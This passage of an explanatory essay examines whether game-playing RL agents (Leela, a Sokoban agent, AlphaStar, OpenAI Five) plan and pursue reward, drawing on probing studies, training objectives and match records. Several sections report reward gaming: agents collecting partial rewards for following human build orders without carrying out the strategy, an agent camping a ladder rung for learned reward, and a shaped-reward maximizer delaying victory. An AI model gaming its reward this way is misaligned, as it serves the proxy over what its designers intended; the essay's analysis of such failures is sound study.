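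The training search missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles. In most of these, the value output incorrectly rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search soon shifted to other moves. Search can correct a tendency to choose bad moves when the network evaluates the resulting positions well, but it helps much less when those evaluations are wrong.

The complete Leela program is therefore much closer to a unified reward maximizer than its network is. An agent that acts directly on its network's output has no separate search to correct its mistakes, so its habits can determine what it does even if it has learned to look ahead.

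### Planning without a supplied model in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from a search, so it had an example of planning to imitate. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no such example. The agent plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The agent trained on 250 million steps of play, without a search procedure or a model of how the game works.

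The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries its activations from one step to the next. It performs three rounds of computation before each action. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this type solved more levels when given extra time before moving. This looks like planning, but researchers could not rule out a complicated set of habits from behaviour alone.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the network's activations at that square. The probes did far better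 than similar ones trained on the board itself, so the activations contained information about the future that the probes could not easily compute from the board.

When drawn as arrows on the grid, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the rounds of computation. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In some levels the network first marked out a short route that was blocked by a wall or another box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are selected cases.

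Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the routes the probes read matched the agent's later actions increasingly well. This shows that the agent was settling on what it would do, but not necessarily that it was finding a better plan. But they also tested versions of the agent saved during training, and those with more readable routes tended to gain more solved levels from the extra time.

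Finally, the researchers altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the activation pattern for "never" at squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for moving that way. When they changed the agent's own route in the network's third layer, it solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials, and when they changed a box's route, it did so in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The interventions in the other two layers also beat random patterns, by smaller margins for the boxes.

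The intervention shows that the routes influence the agent's decisions and aren't just a by-product of them. It doesn't show how well the agent would recover from a bad plan, because Bush and colleagues blocked the short route again at every step. An agent that evaluates its plans might have returned to the shorter route if they had changed its activations only once.

Turner limited his essay's analysis to model-free methods, but the model-free Sokoban agent apparently learned to predict consequences. His argument about reward can still hold, since an agent can plan to get boxes onto targets without representing reward. But the lack of a supplied model is no longer a good reason to assume that an agent doesn't plan.

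The Sokoban study is small, and its setting suits the method. The whole game fits on an 8-by-8 grid, and the network's activations have the same layout, so the researchers knew where to look for a plan. They report further evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. In larger games, researchers may not know which future events to train a probe on, and if a probe finds nothing, the agent may still represent its plans in some other form.

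## AlphaStar: human imitation and a league of opponents

It is easy to say what a perfect agent would do in chess (win the game) or Sokoban (push every box onto a target). It is harder in the video game StarCraft II, because a strategy that beats one strong player may lose to another. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, also trained on more than its wins and losses, so we have to work out what its training rewarded before we can judge whether it pursued that reward.

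StarCraft II is a real-time war game between two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, armies and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they must scout by sending units to find out what the opponent is preparing. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

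AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and acts thousands of times in a ten-minute game, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its network takes in all observations so far and outputs an action. AlphaStar doesn't search as AlphaZero does, which would require an accurate model of the game. It uses its value function only during training, since the policy can act without it. If AlphaStar compares possible futures during a game, its network must have learned to do so, as the Sokoban agent's apparently did.

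### Learning from human games

An agent that learned StarCraft purely by trial and error would miss many good strategies. Vinyals and colleagues imagine a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to build them and use them skilfully over thousands of steps. At first it would lose more games with aircraft than with ground units, so training would discourage it from building aircraft before it had learned to use them well. Turner's imaginary StarCraft glitch is an extreme case of the same problem.

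DeepMind therefore began with imitation pretraining. The network learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained on 16,000 more recordings of wins by very highly rated players. The resulting policy could build every unit in the game, and its strategy varied from one game to the next.

The researchers also extracted a statistic, z, from each recording to summarise the player's strategy. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. The network received z as an extra input and learned to play in the style it described. In 10% of cases the researchers set z to zero, which taught the network to play without a prescribed strategy. AlphaStar played its rated games against humans this way.

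### What the training rewarded

After pretraining, AlphaStar learned from games against other agents. It earned +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for how far away the result was. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a win 10,000 steps away would be worth less than 0.0001, so an agent would have little reason to prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues left out the discount so that the reward would reflect the real goal of winning. They also gave no points for gathering resources or destroying enemy units, whereas OpenAI Five earned hand-designed rewards for such events.

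However, the main agents weren't trained only to win. In some games, they received a z taken from a human game and earned extra reward for following it. One of these rewards was based on the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. Another was based on the number of differences between the lists of what the agent and the human had made. Each type of extra reward was active 25% of the time.

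The training also penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. For example, suppose the imitation policy plays opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10%, but A wins 50% of its games and B wins 60%. A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.2, so an agent trained only to win should always play B.

We now subtract a penalty of 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its most common form takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice has become under the new policy, then averages over the choices that policy makes. With this penalty, always playing B scores 0.2 − 0.23 = −0.03, which is worse than the 0.02 from copying the humans. The best score, about 0.05, comes from playing B 45% of the time. AlphaStar's penalty applied to individual actions rather than whole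 openings, but it could also favour a familiar action over one that wins more often.

The full training objective combined winning, following z and staying close to human play with a standard bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy. None of these alone was the reward, so even a perfect maximizer of their sum would sometimes have accepted a slightly lower chance of winning to play more like a human.

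Oddly, the additions that diluted the goal of winning also made AlphaStar much better at winning. Vinyals and colleagues tested them in smaller experiments, with one map, only Protoss players and shorter training:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone, without reward | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
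| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" bot has 418. The agent that learned without any human data finished below the Very Easy bot, though longer training might have helped it. Starting from human play wasn't enough on its own, since reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation policy without the penalty that keeps the agent close to it. The likely reason is that the penalty and z keep human strategies in use long enough for training to improve them, while an agent trained without the penalty and z abandons any strategy that doesn't work immediately.

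The human data also seem to have made AlphaStar less likely to use some legal advantages. It could target places outside its camera view more precisely than people can, and it could select any group of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human prior, meaning the influence of the imitation policy. A player that wanted only to win and knew about these abilities would have used them. But AlphaStar may never have tried them often enough to learn their value, so its failure to exploit them doesn't show that it had a competing goal of playing like a human.

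Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, rebuilt AlphaStar's training at Tencent and developed an improved version called ROA-Star. They found that agents could earn part of the reward for following z without carrying out the strategy it described. When a human strategy was hard to execute, their agents tended to build the common military units on the list and skip the critical ones. This shows what training selected for, but not whether the agents had any notion of the reward.

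### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

AlphaStar's opponents mattered as much as its rewards. Some StarCraft strategies are non-transitive: A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper in October, uses the simplest case, rock-paper-scissors, to explain a weakness of self-play. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. It beats its latest opponent every time but doesn't get better overall, because it keeps forgetting how to beat earlier ones.

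Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains such a circle with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses the fact that each player can encode at least 1,000 bits of information in the opening moves, before the winner is settled. Each strategy can therefore identify itself, recognise its opponent, and then win or lose according to a fixed table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a circle of this size.

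Nobody would play these strategies, since many of them lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore expect most cycles at middling levels of skill and few among the best or worst players. Plotted with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, this would look like a spinning top. They found this shape in strategies sampled from nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in human chess games too, with the most cycling among players rated between about 1300 and 1700. An agent that starts out weak has to pass through the middle levels of skill, where it can cycle between strategies without getting better.

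Non-transitivity also complicates the idea of a reward maximizer. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock earns the highest possible reward against an opponent that always plays scissors and the lowest against one that always plays paper. Which strategy maximizes the chance of winning therefore depends on the opponents. One way to avoid the problem is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like this is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. But against an opponent that always plays scissors, this mixture wins only a third of the time, while always playing rock wins every time.

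Vinyals and colleagues measured the forgetting directly. In their smaller experiments, an agent that trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also faced older opponents. But against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, the self-play agent won only 46% of its games, compared with 71% for the other agent against its own hardest past version.

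### How the league works

AlphaStar used league training, in which agents train against a growing population of opponents. The training process regularly saved a copy of each agent and added it to the league as a permanent player. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players.

Twelve agents kept learning throughout. Three were main agents, one for each race, which DeepMind wanted to make strong. They trained against one another and every past player. Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and six league exploiters searched for strategies that would beat the league as a whole. Exploiters could win with tricks that most other opponents would easily stop, but this still helped the league because the main agents had to learn to stop those tricks too. This is why DeepMind concluded that "playing to win is insufficient" for training a strong agent.

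To decide which past players an agent should face, the league used a formula called prioritised fictitious self-play. For agent A, the probability of facing player B is:

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

P[A beats B] is A's estimated chance of beating B, and the sum covers every candidate opponent C. By default, the weighting function is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives more weight to harder opponents, and the exponent p controls how strongly. DI-engine, an open-source program that includes a version of league training, offers a squared weighting (p = 2).

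Suppose A beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. A then plays about 1% of these games against the player it usually beats, 28% against its equal and 71% against the player it usually loses to. If A learned to beat that last player 90% of the time, the weights would become 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, and A would play about 93% of these games against its equal.

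With three opponents, a uniform choice would give each a third of the games. In a league of 900 players, a single dangerous opponent would get about one game in 900, so the agent could ignore that opponent and still have an excellent average win rate. The weighting instead pushes the agent to beat every opponent. This makes the main agents' training closer to maximizing the win rate against their hardest opponent than to maximizing the average win rate, although the reward for each game stays the same.

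Main agents spent 50% of their games on opponents from this formula and 35% on self-play, which speeds up learning. The last 15% went to past main exploiters and to older main agents they could no longer beat. When exploiters faced much stronger opponents, the league weighted opponents by x(1 − x) instead, which favours those of about equal strength. In the example, the weights would be 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, so half the games would be against the equal opponent. The exploiters also periodically returned to the imitation policy, which let them start on a different strategy.

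The league seems to have largely worked as DeepMind intended. In the smaller experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Among the Protoss players in the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so their training was making real progress.

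It is less clear that the main agents ended up without serious weaknesses. The main exploiters won less often as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline in their rebuilt league but attributed it to the exploiters, which may have struggled to discover new strategies against strong opponents by exploring freely. When Huang and colleagues gave the exploiters specific human strategies to try, they found more weaknesses, so a drop in exploiters' wins is poor evidence that the main agents had no weaknesses left.

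### Grandmaster, but only for a few games

In 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues report that these ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races. The imitation policy alone had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. League training added about 2,350 points to that average, so imitation alone can't explain the final results.

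DeepMind had also limited the agent's speed after complaints about an earlier version, which beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in all ten test games in December 2018. DeepMind's January announcement of those games, *AlphaStar* (2019), attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, studied the recordings and disagreed. During battles, professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, while AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more, without wasted clicks, in every game it won against MaNa. The version on Battle.net could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to move a camera to see the map. It still reached Grandmaster, so it did not need superhuman speed to play at that level.

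The final version played only 30 games with each race, against opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. This is a large gap, since a weakness that never came up in 30 games could still let a persistent opponent win again and again.

According to Huang and colleagues, Grandmaster players still beat AlphaStar easily in some of the recorded games that DeepMind released, using uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy's base. DeepMind knew about this strategy, which was popular early in the league that produced the 2018 version, before better play displaced it. DeepMind also used a cannon-rush agent as one of 17 test opponents for the 2019 version. The main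 agents improved against those test opponents overall, but a person may carry out the same plan differently enough that the learned defence no longer works.

### MaNa's win and the trapped units

AlphaStar first lost in public in January 2019, when MaNa played a live exhibition game against a new prototype that, like the later ladder version, had to control a camera. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news post on a StarCraft forum, reports that the agent built a large army of one unit, the Stalker. MaNa scouted carefully and beat it with Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers. He also kept harassing AlphaStar's base with a flying transport. One commenter on the post pointed out that AlphaStar responded to the transport in exactly the same way each time, which MaNa noticed and used.

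Korzekwa offers three explanations for the loss: the agent had trouble with the camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had flaws that a good player could find within a few games. He mostly favours the first two. The prototype had trained for only seven days, and the agents that beat MaNa in December had won 94% of their games against agents with about that much training. But he finds the third hard to dismiss, because the versions that people played on Battle.net also failed to change tactics that were not working.

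A later game gives clearer evidence of a context-bound heuristic. A critical essay, also called *AlphaStar*, posted on the forum LessWrong a few days after the paper, describes a game in which AlphaStar, playing Terran, boxed in its new units with its own factories. Terran players can lift many of their buildings into the air and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the buildings, then began to rebuild it before the units could leave. Readers traced the recording to the mid-training version, which had already been through 27 days of league play.

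The agent may well have known how to lift a building. Korzekwa describes a ladder game in which the streamer Lowko's opponent, apparently AlphaStar, lifted its buildings when it had clearly lost. Human players sometimes do this too, and it can delay defeat because the game continues until every building is gone. If AlphaStar played both games, it lifted buildings in a situation where people do, but not in one where doing so would have freed an army. We would expect this if it had learned when to lift buildings from examples, without connecting the action to what it achieves. The comparison is tentative, since the two games may have involved different versions of AlphaStar.

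The essay also criticizes AlphaStar for following a few solid plans with excellent control but hardly reacting to what its opponents were doing. Its author later added an example from an exhibition match against Serral, the 2018 world champion. AlphaStar won four of the five games, far better than the essay had led readers to expect. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack, even while Serral's late-game army was destroying them.

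### The dispute over causal reasoning

The essay attributes these failures to a lack of causal reasoning. A person might think, "If I do X, they could do Y, so I had better do something else." The essay claims that AlphaStar never does this. Instead, if some agent in the league discovers Y, the agents that do X start losing, and training replaces X with something better. Training thus compares moves and countermoves over millions of games, and the final agent keeps only the results.

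This account predicts that AlphaStar should have no good answer to strategies that never arose in its league. The essay cites games against human Zerg players as evidence. High-level Zerg play depends on scouting and reacting, which AlphaStar's Zerg agents never learned to do well, so they relied on early attacks. Its Terran and Protoss agents therefore got no practice against a Zerg player who survives and builds up for a long game, and they did worse against humans who played Zerg this way than against humans who played the other races.

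The essay then makes the much stronger claim that known reinforcement learning methods could never produce genuine causal reasoning, and at best would produce an agent that acts as though it had reasoned. One reader replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find, though perhaps only with enormous resources. The reader's example was AlphaGo Zero's network, which plays Go at a professional level even without search and copes with positions it has never seen. Someone else objected that this network had learned by imitating a search, while AlphaStar had no search to imitate.

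The Sokoban agent is a better example for the reader's side, because it apparently learned to plan with no search to imitate. This suggests that such training can produce planning, at least for small puzzles, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar planned. The walled-in factory and the unchanging army are evidence that AlphaStar often failed to work out the consequences of its actions, whatever its network might have learned with more training.

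Scouting is a useful test of foresight because it takes resources now and helps only if the player uses what it finds. An agent that planned to win would often want to know what its opponent was building. Huang and colleagues found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively in the games DeepMind released. It did scout sometimes, and members of DeepMind's team have shown examples from early in a game. But a policy that hasn't learned to react to the enemy's buildings gains nothing by looking at them, so training does little to strengthen scouting, just as it did little to teach the imaginary ground-unit player to use air units. This explains the weak scouting without assuming that AlphaStar had a goal other than winning.

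Huang and colleagues directly rewarded their agent, ROA-Star, for scouting. They trained a separate part of the system to predict the opponent's hidden buildings, units and research, and rewarded the agent whenever new observations made those predictions more accurate. The agent scouted more and played better. It then played 20 games against each of three professionals, long enough for them to look for weaknesses. It tied with two and beat the third 12–8.

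## OpenAI Five: a hand-designed reward for a team game

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without imitating human players. It earned reward for winning, but also for gaining gold and experience, destroying buildings and much else. An agent that maximized this reward perfectly might not always play to win, so we need to examine the reward before asking how well OpenAI Five pursued it.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. The teams have bases in opposite corners of a map, and three paths called lanes connect them. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base. Towers guard the way to each base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along the lanes, and heroes who kill them earn experience, which makes them stronger, and gold, which buys items. As in StarCraft, players see only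 what is near their own units and buildings.

### One network for five heroes

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a recurrent network with about 159 million parameters. Five copies with identical parameters play together, one for each hero, and each carries its own activations from step to step. Each copy acts every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game.

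OpenAI trained the network with PPO, one of the two methods Turner named when he limited his essay to model-free policy gradients. The agent played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Training ran for ten months, during which OpenAI kept changing the network, its inputs and the game. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the researchers carried over the old parameters more than twenty times, a process they called surgery. When they added an input, for example, they gave it a weight of zero, so the network played exactly as before until training changed that weight.

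These repairs left OpenAI Five far from the best policy that this kind of training could find. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the game, and after two months that agent beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games.

The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Hand-written scripts bought its items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items. Mistakes in these areas are weak evidence of what the network had learned.

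### What the reward paid for

Berner and colleagues chose the rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. "Team" rewards go to all five heroes, and "hero" rewards go only to the hero responsible.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, per full bar | 5 | Team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | Team |
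| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine (a healing building) | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking mega creeps (much stronger creeps) | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis (an item that revives a hero once) | 5 | Team |
| Death of the courier | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| Gaining experience, per point | 0.002 | Hero |
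| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
| Spending gold on items without the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health, per full bar | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (the energy for spells), per full bar | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly creep to deny the enemy its gold | 0.15 | Hero |
| Each second outside an assigned lane | −0.15 | Hero |

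Killing an enemy hero has a negative weight because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the researchers wanted to reduce the total reward for it.

The training code then subtracts the five enemies' average reward from each hero's reward, so if both teams collect gold equally fast, the gold adds nothing to either team's reward. When OpenAI announced an early version of the agent, it explained that this stops the two teams from finding situations in which both gain (OpenAI, 2018).

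The code also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so without this step the late game would produce most of the reward and training would put too little weight on the opening. The reward for barracks would be 6 at the start, 1.30 after 30 minutes and 0.28 after an hour, while the reward for winning stays at 5.

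Finally, a setting called team spirit, written τ, controls how far the heroes share their rewards. If hero i has earned ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose a hero can take 500 gold, worth a reward of 3, or let a teammate take 600, worth 3.6. With τ at 0.3, the hero's reward is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28 for taking the gold and 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.22, for leaving it. With τ at 1, the hero's reward is 0.6 for taking the gold and 0.72 for leaving it, so the hero should leave it.

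OpenAI wanted the heroes to act for the team, which means a τ of 1, but it started training at 0.3. When all five heroes share every reward, each one's reward depends heavily on what the other four did, so a hero can't easily learn which of its own actions helped. In small experiments, a τ of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but intermediate values soon did better. The objective therefore changed during training from a partly individual reward to a shared one.

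### When extra rewards are harmless

Researchers call this use of extra rewards reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Give every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

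F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and a game passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 4 and 0, the extra rewards are 3, −1 and −4, which add up to −2. The middle potentials cancel, so the total is always the last potential minus the first. If every finished game has a potential of 0, the extra rewards from a given starting state add up to the same number whatever the agent does. Adding the same number to every policy's return can't change which policy is best. The cancellation also works with a smaller γ. The theorem's converse is that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

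Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this idea but state that its guarantees "do not apply here". They don't say why, but three features of the reward may explain it. If gold had a potential of 0.006 per unit, a hero that gained 100 gold and lost it again would receive 0.6 and then −0.6. OpenAI Five's reward includes the 0.6 but not the −0.6. Because rewards are also weighted by time, a hero that loses health worth 1 at minute 10 and recovers it at minute 20 receives −0.6 and then 0.36, which don't cancel. Finally, the training code doesn't subtract the rewards for gold and towers when the game ends.

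A perfect maximizer of this reward would sometimes accept a lower chance of winning to collect another reward. Suppose a team at minute 30 can finish the game now with a 99% chance of winning, or destroy another barracks first and then finish with a 95% chance. Winning is worth 5 and, because of the subtraction, losing is worth −5. Finishing now is worth 4.90. Destroying the barracks first is worth 4.50 plus 1.30 for the barracks, or 5.80 before a small discount for waiting, so the maximizer should delay.

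The researchers found by accident that reward and winning also diverged in the real system. While debugging, one of them set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, and the team thinks this is why training had never found the improvement. Nobody knows why setting the parameters to zero helped when random changes to them always made the agent worse.

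### Paying for means as well as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example of such a mixture in which a small reward for a means ruins the result. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. At each step it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to a goal with a reward of, say, 100, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

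Suppose a designer notices that the stepping stone leads to the goal and gives the agent a reward of 5 for being there. The round trip now earns about 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever. Under the original reward, that policy loses 1 at every step, which is the worst any policy could do.

Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent being able to reach the goal only rarely but visit the stepping stone any number of times. Their theorem covers only this example, but they point to similar behaviour in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung collecting the learned reward.

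Dota 2 has both features, since a team can win a game only once but can collect gold throughout. OpenAI Five still finished its games, and the adjustments to its reward probably helped. A team is rewarded for gold only to the extent that it out-earns its enemies, and for each tower only once. The time weighting also limits what a team could gain by waiting. If it kept the same lead in income forever, all the future reward from that lead would equal only about 20 minutes' worth at the current weight. The opponent in training was also a copy of the agent, which would win if it got the chance.

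OpenAI also tried rewarding agents only for winning, first in 2018 with an earlier program for one-on-one games. That agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professionals, compared with 90 for the best version with shaped rewards. Berner and colleagues later tried this on a small scale in the five-player game. Their agent reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. It coordinated fights well near the end of games but played the opening less effectively, as we might expect when the only reward comes at the end.

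The extra rewards therefore sped up learning a great deal, but an agent could learn competent teamwork without them. Neither experiment ran at OpenAI Five's scale, so we can't tell whether an agent rewarded only for winning, with the same resources, would have played in a different style.

### Predicting the next attack

OpenAI Five played without a search procedure, so any looking ahead had to happen inside its network. To find out whether it did, Berner and colleagues attached small networks that used its activations to predict future events, such as whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. Training these building predictors left the main network unchanged, so the information they used was already in its activations.

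Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, followed such predictions through two games against OG, the reigning world champions. In the first game, the predictors predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to take them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy's base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

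This evidence is weaker than that from the Sokoban agent because Raiman and colleagues did not compare their predictors with ones trained on the game state itself, or alter the activations to see whether the agent's behavior would change. If the agent habitually attacked the middle towers whenever its heroes gathered nearby, an observer could predict the attack a minute ahead even if the agent had compared no alternatives. The change when the defender arrived could reflect a revised plan or a habit of leaving defended towers alone.

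A separate program picked OpenAI Five's heroes, and it did use search. Teams take turns picking before a game, and at each turn the program chose the hero that gave its team the best estimated chance of winning if the opponents replied with their strongest picks. It used the network's estimates for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of line-ups. Like AlphaZero's search, it optimized only the chance of winning. The rewards for gold and towers could affect its picks only by changing how OpenAI Five played.

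### Gold now or victory later

OpenAI pointed to the agent's strategy as a sign of long-term thinking. The 2018 version often gave up its own safe lane to control the enemy's. Its heroes also stopped collecting gold so that they could attack towers together. But the agent was directly rewarded for destroying towers. Each of the five heroes received 2.25 for an outer tower, which together equals the reward for 1,875 gold. An agent that maximized only the next minute's reward might also stop collecting gold to attack a tower, so this behaviour doesn't show that OpenAI's agent was giving anything up to win.

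Berner and colleagues' experiment with the discount factor is more informative. They took an agent trained to value rewards over roughly the next three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The agent could therefore learn from consequences many minutes away. But, as in the dispute over AlphaStar, training may have reinforced actions that led to later rewards without teaching the agent to predict those rewards during a game.

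The agent's spending looked more impatient. It quickly used up items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity. Against OG, it also paid gold early in the game to revive dead heroes immediately, which professionals rarely do. According to Player.One, a gaming news site, OpenAI's Greg Brockman was not surprised, because AI generally favours short-term gains. The reward may have encouraged this, since it gives heroes credit for gaining gold and does not penalize them for spending it. But early spending can also be good strategy, and OpenAI Five won the match against OG.

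OpenAI Five learned to vary its play with the state of the game. Early in training it forced large fights whatever the situation, and it had no way to recover if they went badly. The final agent still relied on large fights, but when it was behind it avoided them and gathered resources. A single objective would explain this switch, but so would two separate habits, one for when it was ahead and one for when it was behind.

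### Lessons that training had to undo

Some habits that the agents learned early later kept them from playing better. Roshan, a powerful monster that guards the Aegis, easily killed the heroes at the start of training, so they learned never to approach it and still avoided it once they were strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues worked around this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak heroes sometimes beat it.

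At another stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought whoever came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because it left the resources of the other two lanes to the enemy. The researchers added the penalty for leaving assigned lanes to correct this, although a later test suggested that the agent might have abandoned the strategy without it.

OpenAI's earlier one-on-one program had similar trouble with unfamiliar opponents. In March 2017 it beat other bots but played poorly against humans. OpenAI then randomized the units' health, speed and other properties in training, and the program began to beat people. When one test player later found a way to win consistently, the team increased the randomization and the player started to lose. More varied training probably replaced narrow responses with more general ones, but the program adapted only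 after that training.

OpenAI Five still had a few odd habits. It sometimes placed four wards, items that reveal part of the map, on the same spot. nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team who answered questions on Reddit, explained that a script bought the wards and that heroes often used up unwanted items right away, especially when they had no room for something better, which makes the waste look fairly sensible. The agent also left single creeps alive in camps where new ones appear only once the camp is empty. nadipity's simplest explanation was that it had not learned how the camps worked.

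### The world champions and the public

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. The Wire noted that its heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although the map is large and a team must spread out to hold an advantage. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG tried to exploit it with an unusual line-up, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, but had little time to find a weakness in two games.

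OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21. In 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, it won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 different teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, its win rate was about 99.0%, which probably slightly understates its performance because many people left when they were already losing.

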